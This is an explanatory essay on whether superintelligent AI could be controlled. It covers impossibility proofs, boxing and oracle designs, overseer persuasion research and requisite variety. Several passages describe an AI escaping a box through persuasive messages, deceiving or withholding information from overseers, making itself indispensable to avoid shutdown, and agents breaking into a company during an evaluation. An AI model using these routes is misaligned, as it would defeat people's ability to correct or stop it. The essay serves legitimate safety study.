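# Would better communication channels make superintelligent AI uncontrollable?

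## What control means, and what has been proved impossible

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some researchers argue that people would lose control of such a system because it could communicate faster and in ways they can't read, while human attention stayed as slow as it is. Whether they are right depends partly on how much influence counts as control. Researchers disagree widely about this, and an argument that rules out a high degree of control may not rule out a lower one. The same caution applies to the impossibility proofs that accompany many forecasts of lost control. The best known is mathematically sound, but it covers less than its title suggests.

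### Three definitions and a patient

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when its passenger orders it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses its model of the passenger to guess that he is looking for a restroom, so it drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car takes him to the gym because a workout would do him good. Each successive kind relies less on the passenger's words and more on the system's judgement, and Yampolskiy grants that under delegated control the AI is in control.

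In *Control Inversion*, an essay on why superintelligent agents would absorb power, Aguirre (2025) defines meaningful human control by five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. He distinguishes control from alignment, because a system's goals might match people's exactly while it worked so much faster, and in so much more depth, that human control would be impossible or meaningless.

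Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the person and leave the machine for later. Control, for them, is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The qualifications exclude some odd cases: nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, and nobody who wins a lottery honestly was in control of winning. Chin and colleagues then distinguish the entity, which sets the goals, from the system, which is whatever the entity uses to reach them. They list four requirements:

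1. The entity can set goals and later reset them.
2. The system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. The system has requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in its way.
4. The goals of the system's parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it is always relative to who has it and at what level.

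A patient under general anaesthetic for gall bladder surgery is a hard case for all three. She has put herself in the care of somebody who knows far more than she does, and she cannot speak for two hours.

Yampolskiy's scheme fits the patient before the operation. Under explicit control, the surgeon would have operated immediately, in the consulting room. She instead has implicit control, because the surgeon carries out her request safely and at a sensible time. If the surgeon then finds a suspicious growth and removes it without waking her, because she would surely want that, the control becomes aligned. These labels describe how the surgeon treats her request, but not whether she can withdraw it.

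On the ordinary meaning of Aguirre's five terms, the patient has only one of the five properties. She could not follow the operation even if she were awake, and while unconscious she cannot change its goal, override a decision or call a halt. She does have boundaries, which she set in advance by signing a consent form and which the law and the theatre staff enforce.

By Chin and colleagues' standard, she has a good deal of control. Her goal was attainable, it would not have happened by itself, and gall bladder surgery achieves it reliably. The surgical team does the sensing, deciding and intervening for her, and professional training and the law keep the team's goals close to hers. Only the ability to reset goals lapses, for two hours. She keeps higher-level control over her health while losing lower-level control over the course of the operation.

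A forecast that people will one day relate to AI systems as patients do to surgeons therefore describes a loss of control under Aguirre's definition, but possibly not under Chin and colleagues'. Both definitions have drawbacks. If control requires comprehensibility, showing that machines will exchange messages people cannot read is enough to show a loss of control, even without showing any consequences. Under the goal-based definition, which includes sufficient alignment among its requirements, a well-meaning system that nobody could correct or stop might leave people "in control" for as long as they got what they wanted. Chin and colleagues accept something close to this, since their framework is meant to cover people who keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI. People can also lose control in this sense through AI far below superintelligence, without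 any AI gaining it.

The plainer sense of control, which lies between these, is the ability to set what a system does, correct it and stop it. The patient has this control until the anaesthetic takes effect and again after she wakes. In the meantime she depends on people in the room who could stop the surgeon. They can judge the work because they are roughly the surgeon's equals, which no human would be to a superintelligence.

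*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates comprehension, which is understanding how a system works and what it will do, from instruction, which is telling it what to do. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially after comprehension and instruction have failed. The main example is pulling the plug, which overrides every other instruction. On this definition, people may still be able to control a system they can't understand.

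*Human Control* (2023) puts the stop button into symbols. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 that the system shuts down. Obedience is the condition

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

so that the system would certainly shut down if anyone forced the request into existence. A weaker condition, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, requires only that a request and a refusal never occur together in practice. The gap between them matters, because a system that made sure nobody ever asked would satisfy the weaker condition and could still violate the stronger. Obedience also needs a partner, vigilance: the human has to request shutdown whenever it is needed. Even an obedient system with a vigilant human can escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it would do more harm than letting it run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same trap in an organisation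 that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Halfway through the operation, the patient would not want the surgeon to stop either.

### The containment proof

The best-known impossibility result about superintelligence comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues first presented it in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021).

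They build on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop running on that input. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no predictor can be right about every program.

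The containment proof turns a harm detector into a halting detector.

1. Assume a program Harm(R, D) that takes any program R with any input D, always finishes, and returns TRUE exactly when running R on D would harm humans. A guard program could then block R whenever the answer is TRUE and let it run otherwise.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two lines. The first line runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
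3. T runs in isolation and hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if it reaches its second line, and it reaches its second line only if T stops.
4. Hand HaltHarm, with (T, I) as its input, to the detector. The result is Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.
5. The detector would thus settle the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can, so the detector cannot exist.

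Alfonseca and colleagues extend this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program), that it can take as input anything such a machine could run, and that it is written in a language containing the harmful routine. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

This added step is the weak one, because a program that can run any other program need not harm anyone afterwards. For example, a simulator that runs whatever program it receives and prints the result has universal computing power, but a reader of its code can see that it never calls HarmHumans(). The right answer for this simulator is therefore FALSE on every input. The undecidable cases arise when a system, like HaltHarm, makes a harmful act depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. A superintelligence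 might well do that, but being able to run any program does not imply that it will.

The theorem establishes that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input. It leaves open whether somebody can show that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues note in the 2021 version that Turing's result does not stop anyone from predicting that some given program will halt. One of their own examples, the busy beaver, now supports this point more strongly than it did then. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2021 the five-state case was still open. The champion, dating from 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs had not been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed the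 1989 champion with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues rules out a guard that blocks every harmful run and permits every harmless one, but it allows a guard that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. Such a guard would let no harm through, though it would also block many harmless programs. In the extreme case, it would block everything and be perfectly safe but useless. People who insist on safety would therefore lose some of the system's use.

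Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could work through all their possible states, and nothing about them is strictly undecidable. This popular objection to the proof is weaker than it looks, because a computer with M bits of memory has 2<sup>M</sup> states. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which then needs checking by an even bigger one.

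Between 2016 and 2021 the claim became more modest. The preprint's abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the journal's abstract calls only total containment impossible. The journal version also discusses approximation. People accept imperfect solutions to other incomputable problems, such as checking source code, and the best case for containment is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. Alfonseca and colleagues add that nobody can prove that opening an app on a telephone will not set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch, yet people use their telephones anyway. They doubt that this practical kind of safety carries over to superintelligence, but concede that computability theory cannot settle the question. Haider reaches a similar conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. She defines complete control as fully predicting a system's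 actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She argues that nobody can have such control and recommends imperfect containment and risk management instead.

### Designers can choose which programs to build

The main reply to the proof is that it concerns arbitrary programs, which designers do not have to build. Melo and colleagues develop this reply furthest. They accept the undecidability, which they derive from Rice's theorem: no program can decide, for arbitrary programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack. They propose building systems only from a finite set of components and operations, each proved to have the desired property and to preserve it in combination. This gives an endless list of possible systems, all guaranteed to have the property.

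Their main example is the class of systems that always halt. A feed-forward neural network belongs to this class because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic between input and output. Let a judge function J(i, o) return TRUE when output o is acceptable for input i. If the input has L bits, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and a checker could run the network on each one and apply J to the output. It is therefore decidable whether the network is aligned, in the narrow sense of satisfying J.

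Checking every input by brute force is also hopeless, because each additional bit of input doubles the work. Forty characters of plain text (320 bits) already allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge examines each output the network computes, and if the judge rejects it, the filter substitutes a dummy output that is known to be acceptable. A one-line proof then shows that every output leaving the system satisfies J by construction.

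Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of proposal. Formal verification, which proves that software meets its specification, works for highly restricted programs such as those for train scheduling. But superintelligent machines, they argue, will be written in languages that can express any computation, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input. This seems unavoidable to them if such machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

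The part about languages does not hold up. A language that can express any computation can also express very tame ones, and a limit on the number of steps makes any program stop. Developers already do this with language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and could in theory go on forever if they never happened to pick the token that ends the text. The part about sensors and the state of the world has more force, and several concessions by Melo and colleagues bear it out:

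- A model that always halts can become part of a system that does not. Put it in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, and the guarantee lapses, because the judge approved single outputs and never considered the sequence. The proposed remedy is a global counter, or some built-in mechanism that drives the system to a final state. They would like few enough final states for human specialists to go through carefully, about 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32.
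- Decidable does not mean aligned. The same construction will produce a system that provably fails the judge's test.
- Somebody has to write the judge function, and in practice they expect this to be the main difficulty.

They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. That is plausible for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but much less so for a system in charge of something already under way, such as surgery, where doing nothing is also dangerous.

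Self-modification is another problem for the reply, since a guarantee about a class of programs gives little assurance about a system that can modify itself out of that class. Haider gives the example of a system that acts only when it can prove the consequences good, and has to design a more powerful successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so the older system cannot certify in advance everything the newer one will prove. It could still check the newer system's proofs one at a time, at its own slower pace.

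So the reply succeeds against the claim that nobody can ever show a powerful system to be safe. It replaces the mathematical question with a practical one: how much useful ability can a program have if people must be able to verify it? A fixed network with a precisely defined test can have some. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could have, and the theorem does not settle it. Aguirre allows that a route through formally verified systems might exist, though he thinks taking it would mean a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

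### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues from the meaning of "superintelligence", without relying on computer science, that people cannot control one in any possible world. His ten-step argument depends mainly on three premises. The first is that a superintelligence is by its essence more intelligent than every human. The second is that whoever solves the control problem can limit what the superintelligence does. The third is that whoever limits what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is. If humans solved the control problem, some human would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

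The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the premise that links limits to intelligence. Rudnick knows that this premise fails as a general rule. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* takes over an infected ant's muscles and makes it bite down on a leaf, yet nobody thinks the fungus is more intelligent than the ant. He responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences. This rules out the fungus as a counterexample, but it also leaves the premise untested, since no superintelligence is available to test it on. The restricted premise is also very close to the conclusion it is supposed to support, and Rudnick admits that he does not know why superintelligence should be special in this way.

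Rudnick's positive case is an analogy with chess. No human can beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in a fair game. A human might beat it if he had days to think and it had only minutes, or if he had help from a stronger computer, but Rudnick counts these as cheats. In the real world, he argues, the only rules are the laws of physics, so the contest is simply one intelligence against another. But the laws of physics also allow the cheats. People who build a system decide what it starts with, how long it runs and which other machines watch it, and a chess player who gives up a queen before the first move can lose to someone much weaker. We don't know whether such advantages would be enough against a superintelligence, and no definition can settle that.

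Rudnick takes two objections more seriously. The first is that people might give a system a goal while it is no smarter than they are, and it might keep that goal as it improves, because changing the goal would look like a loss judged by the goal it already has. The usual example is that Gandhi would not press a button that made him want to kill. The second is that a superintelligence might consent to limits. Rudnick replies by distinguishing significant from insignificant control. A limit is significant only if it would not have existed without human intervention and lasts as long as the superintelligence does. An implanted goal might change, if only because a cosmic ray flips a bit, and a superintelligence can withdraw its consent at any time.

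This reply undermines the conclusion he set out to prove, that control exists in no possible world. There is a possible world in which the implanted goal happens to last, and in that world the limit meets both of his conditions. He has shown only that nobody could know beforehand that the goal would last, so control can't be guaranteed. His standard would also rule out significant control of ordinary machines such as lifts, because cosmic rays threaten every machine.

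In practice, consent is still a weak basis for control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers why a superintelligence might accept constraints it could overcome. If the reason is that it values being constrained, the alignment problem returns. It might instead accept correction because human trust and legitimate institutions are useful to it. The paper's historical comparison is with emergency powers, which, from the Roman dictators onwards, tended to grow and become normal once the conditions that held them in check weakened. The doubt about consent therefore rests on political experience much more than on logic.

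### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He supports it with paradoxes, a trade-off and many impossibility results from other fields. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and agrees that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully controlled.

Against explicit control he offers a paradox similar to "this sentence is false". If a system obeys the order "Disobey!", it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so it cannot follow the order. This is correct, and it applies equally to people and trained animals. It shows that requiring a system to obey every order anyone can utter is incoherent, but it doesn't affect control over the orders that make sense.

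Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is better. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy observes that such an AI would answer to a distant, improved humanity that does not exist and whose values living people might find repellent. People who delegate that much are not in control, even if the results are good.

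Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as mixtures, each of which gives up some safety for some control or the reverse: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." The car in his own example seems to be a counterexample, because when it pulls over onto the shoulder, the passenger gets what he ordered and comes to no harm. Yampolskiy answers that neither result is guaranteed, and his thesis is that no kind of control delivers both safety and control with 100% certainty. He needs a further premise to reach a practical verdict, and he supplies it when he writes that for existential risks there is no such thing as partial safety.

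The best objection is to this last step. Hardly anything people build, including bridges, meets a standard of complete certainty, so failing to meet it does not set AI apart. High stakes are a reason to demand very low risk, but a method that cut the chance of extinction from one in two to one in a million would still be extremely valuable, even though Yampolskiy's scheme would class the AI as uncontrolled in both cases. He quotes a related objection from Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist about AI, who notes that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. He also quotes Everitt and Hutter, who observe that humans have an advantage over any escaping machine because they choose its goals. Yampolskiy's main response is to shift the burden of proof by pointing out that nobody has proved the problem solvable either, which is true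 but leaves the question open.

Yampolskiy makes a stronger version of the argument in interviews. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses a set of language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, including his comparison of lasting AI control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that because the system keeps learning and changing, and a catastrophe allows no second attempt, safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. With a steady 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over a century and about 63% over a millennium. But the comparison depends on the annual risk staying above some positive minimum. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%.

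A proof can't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures arriving along the way. The two agree on the current state of the technology and that extinction would be bad, but disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from failures.

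### The proofs grant the overseer perfect observation

The argument that unreadable communication leads to lost control relies on the premise that people cannot set, correct or stop what a system does if they cannot follow what passes through its channels, the routes by which it exchanges information with people, other AI systems and the world. The impossibility results do not support this premise, because none of them assumes a limit on what the overseer can see.

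In the containment proof, the detector receives the complete program, R, and its complete input, D, including the state of the world. It can run for any finite amount of time, and it still fails. In the version by Melo and colleagues, the verifier likewise has every byte of the model and of the judge function. Changing the bandwidth between machine and overseer would therefore not affect the result. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even a minimal channel to a confined superintelligence is risky, but their proof does not rely on it.

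Rudnick's argument rests only on a ranking of intelligence and does not consider information. He would draw the same conclusion even if humans could read the superintelligence's every thought in plain English and at leisure. The "Disobey!" paradox concerns the content of an order that has been received correctly.

Communication becomes relevant with the constructive proposals. Vigilance requires people to request shutdown whenever it is needed, which they cannot do if they cannot tell when it is needed. *Human Control* lists deception and withholding information among the ways an agent could exploit this. Exhaustive checking takes 2<sup>L</sup> trials for an input of L bits, so the difficulty of verifying a system grows exponentially with the width of its input channel. The filter guarantees only the outputs that pass through it, so the guarantee does not cover any effect the system has on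 the world by a route the judge does not monitor.

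## The channel from an AI system to the outside world

An obvious way to make sure that nothing bypasses the filter is to give a powerful system only one narrow output channel and put someone in charge of it. Containment of this kind is among the oldest proposals for handling a superintelligence. The oldest argument about channels is the objection that a contained system is safe only while very little gets out, but people would build one only for its output.

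### A prisoner with slow keepers

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied with a thought experiment in which a person is locked in a house with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Vinge writes that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

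At that ratio, the prisoner has almost two years to think about the next page while his keeper spends one minute reading the last one, and about 19,000 years while the keeper takes a week's holiday. The connection is as narrow as before, but the extra thinking time partly makes up for its limited capacity, because the prisoner can choose every word he sends with enormous care.

The story assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. A human prisoner would, but a machine's aims depend on how people made it. The keepers also own the hardware, so they could slow the machine down, or pause it after every message, until it had no more time to think than they did. They would then wait much longer for its answers. Even with a thousand years to write a letter, a prisoner who knew nothing about his keepers could misjudge its reader, so the information that reaches the machine matters as well as the messages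 it sends.

Vinge calls a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity" and suspects it is the lesser problem. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. If a superintelligence differed from people as people differ from dogs, running it more slowly would not make people its equals.

He separately answers Drexler's other suggestion, which was to build rules into the machine. He thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Because this argument depends on how buyers and rivals behave, it would hold even if every box worked perfectly.

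### The uselessness of a perfect seal

Developers might contain a system very tightly by running it inside a simulated world with its own laws of physics, designed so that nothing done inside affects anything outside. But a simulation that let no information out would be pointless, because developers need to observe the system to find out whether it behaves well. What they observe then influences what they do. They will presumably have kept some way to give the system more access, because many of the benefits they hope for depend on it.

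A system that had read human writing could also predict how observers would react to what they saw, even if nobody spoke to it. Sealing the system off properly would mean keeping out information about people, but the design of the simulated world would contain hints about its designers. So it seems that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

"Almost certainly" rests on a guess about psychology, that any group of observers would let the system out if they saw the right thing. That is plausible for a mind far beyond ours, but nobody has demonstrated it, and the containment proof doesn't support it because that proof concerns programs that check other programs. The guess is much less plausible for early systems of modest ability. Developers could study those in a simulated world, leave them there if they disliked what they saw, and otherwise relax the restrictions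 in stages, beginning with limited conversation.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats containment, which he calls boxing, as a form of capability control. Capability control prevents bad outcomes by limiting what a system can do, whereas motivation selection tries to shape its goals. Boxing is difficult because the system must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. Boxing can be physical or informational, as a table of Bostrom's methods by Alfonseca and colleagues shows, and it covers both sensors and anything the system can move. At the extreme, people could put the machine in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and give up its benefits altogether. Otherwise, somebody has to read the output, and Bostrom says, "Human beings are not secure systems",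 as quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*

An imperfect box may still be worth having. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear power station might fail. In their tree a catastrophe needs six conditions at once:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
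- somebody builds the system that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the system safe goals;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but the structure implies that halving the chance of the third condition would halve the chance of catastrophe if the other five stayed equally likely. Developers who trusted the box might put less work into the AI's goals, however, which could make another condition more likely. Barrett and Baum also mention Goertzel and Pitt's dissenting argument that connecting an AI to the world could make it safer in some circumstances.

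### Twenty answers or a thousand tokens

Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a disease and can consult two contained AI systems. One may answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and the other may write a single report of 1,000 tokens.

The 20 yes-or-no answers carry 20 bits, which allows 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different messages. If the 1,000-token report draws on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>1,000</sup> = 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible reports, so it can carry at most about 16,600 bits. Nearly all of these reports are gibberish. If only ten tokens would make sense at each step, 10<sup>1,000</sup> reports remain, or about 3,300 bits, which is still about 166 times the capacity of the 20 answers.

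Twenty answers can be very useful to people who already know what they are choosing between. If the laboratory has a numbered list of a million compounds, it can ask whether the best one is in the first half, then keep halving what remains until a single compound is left after 20 questions. It gets no explanation and has to test the compound itself. It also can't learn of a compound that isn't on the list. The report could describe a new compound, explain how it works and propose an experiment that could disprove the idea.

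The possible harm follows a different rule. Let m be a message, a(m) what the users do when they receive it, and L the harm that results. The worst the system can bring about through this channel is

max<sub>m</sub> L(a(m)),

the greatest harm over all the messages it could send. Capacity fixes how many messages there are, but puts no limit on L. Suppose the laboratory's last question is whether the compound is safe enough to give to millions of patients without a trial, and a health ministry will act on the reply. A false "yes" could then kill a great many people, although it carries one bit and contains no argument. The ministry's trust does all the work. If the ministry insists on a trial whatever the system answers, the same "yes" authorises only a trial. At the other end of the scale, a system could send astronomers a hundred megabytes of star positions and endanger nobody, so long as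 they only plotted them.

The short channel does have an advantage. Before asking a yes-or-no question, the laboratory can write down what it would do after each answer, and drop the question if a false answer would lead to an intolerable action. For 20 questions fixed in advance, that means examining 40 possible answers, plus any combinations that matter. Nobody can do this for 10<sup>1,000</sup> possible reports. Users have to decide how to respond to a report after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

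An oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on controlling and using oracles, finds considerable challenges even in this narrow design. One proposed variant limits how much the oracle can transmit. In another, developers score the oracle only on occasions when they keep its answer sealed and later compare it with what happened, so it chooses each answer as though nobody would ever read it. An oracle asked to forecast next year's wheat harvest would gain nothing by wording its answer to sway farmers. The method works only for questions whose answers can later be checked against events, which excludes most of what people would want from the 1,000-token report.

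### How far text moves its readers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much written conversation influences people. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They registered their plans before collecting the data.

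In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were randomly assigned a persuader and were not told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic instead. The human persuaders ranged from survey workers to finalists and semi-finalists of major debating competitions, including four world champions. The best persuaders in every group except the survey workers won prizes of up to £1,000.

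| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | about 8 further hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

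The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

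In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

In one condition of the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Narrowing the channel therefore reduced the AI's influence, at least here. But cutting message length by about four-fifths and slowing the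 replies removed only about 30% of the effect, which left the AI about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans in the study.

The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, each by almost 12 points, about twice the drop in their enjoyment or sense of being understood. The unrestricted AI had made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. What makes a report informative therefore seems to be much the same as what makes it persuasive, and these results measure the old trade-off between usefulness and containment.

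Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### An overseer who has been warned

The participants in these experiments were not acting as overseers. An overseer knows that the text comes from an AI and has reason to suspect its purpose. Knowing the source may not help much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But these experiments did not test the effect of warning readers that the writer may be trying to deceive them.

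The participants' decisions also differed from an overseer's. Moving 13 or 14 points along a scale of agreement with a policy, or giving up some of a £1 bonus, is a much smaller step than breaking a rule that one's job is to enforce. An overseer can also take a day over an answer, look up the claims and ask a colleague. Expertise gave participants only modest protection against the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among those who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the more knowledgeable participants were well-informed members of the public with no time to check anything.

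Other differences make the overseer's position worse. The participants talked with an unfamiliar system for a quarter of an hour, whereas an overseer might work with the same system every day for a year, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The models were from 2025 and 2026 and fell well short of superintelligence. They also followed a strategy the researchers had set, with the same wording for everyone from the first minute, and had not studied any one reader at length.

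When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading is reassuring for public opinion, but it doesn't help if an overseer has already been persuaded to approve something irreversible.

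The experiments therefore show that a machine can out-argue skilled people using only plain text. They don't come close to showing that a prepared overseer with a narrow task would give in. Hackenburg and colleagues do list influence over human auditors as a danger of persuasive AI, one for which their results are indirect evidence.

### The channel is already open

Developers have largely opened existing AI systems to the outside world by selling access to them. Vinge and Bostrom wrote as if people would decide whether to open the box at some point in the future. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

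Developers have gone further by turning models into agents. An agent can use tools, which are programs that it starts by writing a short command, and many agents now have their own accounts and internet access. This changes the channel in a way that a count of bits doesn't measure. In the earlier setup, a keeper read each message and chose how to respond. When software carries out the message, whoever gave the agent permission has already determined a(m), and a dozen tokens may be enough to send a payment or delete a database. The remaining barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

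Vinge's prediction about competition has held up better than his thought experiment about a prisoner. An agent that can book a flight sells better than one that can only recommend it. *Superintelligence 13* adds that a carefully boxed AI might fall behind someone else's unboxed one, in which case containment would be a temporary measure. The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, because a contained system might be nearly as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable position.

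None of these systems is a superintelligence, and a developer could still keep a later, more capable model off the network. That would mean denying its strongest model the access that weaker ones already have, when customers would pay most for that access. Developers who do connect such a model can still decide which commands software executes at once and which must wait for a person or an institution to approve them.

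## How much information a controller needs

Requiring approval for commands keeps people in charge only if they can approve them fast enough. Results from cybernetics and control theory, which study how machines, animals and organisations are steered, show exactly how much information a controller needs. These results partly support the argument that people will lose control of systems they can't follow, because a controller that gets too little information, or gets it too late, will fail however clever it is. But the amount it needs depends on how the system behaves when left alone, and the formulas don't include the volume of the system's own messages.

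### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. He treated control as a game in which a disturbance makes a move, the controller sees it and responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. The controller tries to keep the outcome the same whatever the disturbance does. A player's variety is the number of different moves it has, or the base-2 logarithm of that number when measured in bits.

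If the moves have probabilities, entropy takes the place of the simple count. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub>8 = 3 bits, and a certainty has none. The law then becomes

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

Suppose a dial with eight positions should stay at zero. A disturbance pushes it clockwise by zero to seven notches, all equally likely, which amounts to 3 bits of variation. The controller can either leave the dial alone or turn it back one notch, so its response contains at most 1 bit. At least 2 bits of variation must therefore remain in the dial's final position, as much as in four equally likely outcomes. The controller can reach this minimum by turning the dial back one notch after an odd push and leaving it alone after an even one. The dial then ends at 0, 2, 4 or 6, each a quarter of the time.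 With eight responses, one for each possible push, the controller could return the dial to zero every time.

This form of the law needs some simplifying assumptions. For any fixed response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes, as they do on the dial. The controller must see the disturbance before it responds. Its response should follow from the disturbance by a fixed rule, because a controller that acts partly at random adds variation and does worse than the formula's minimum.

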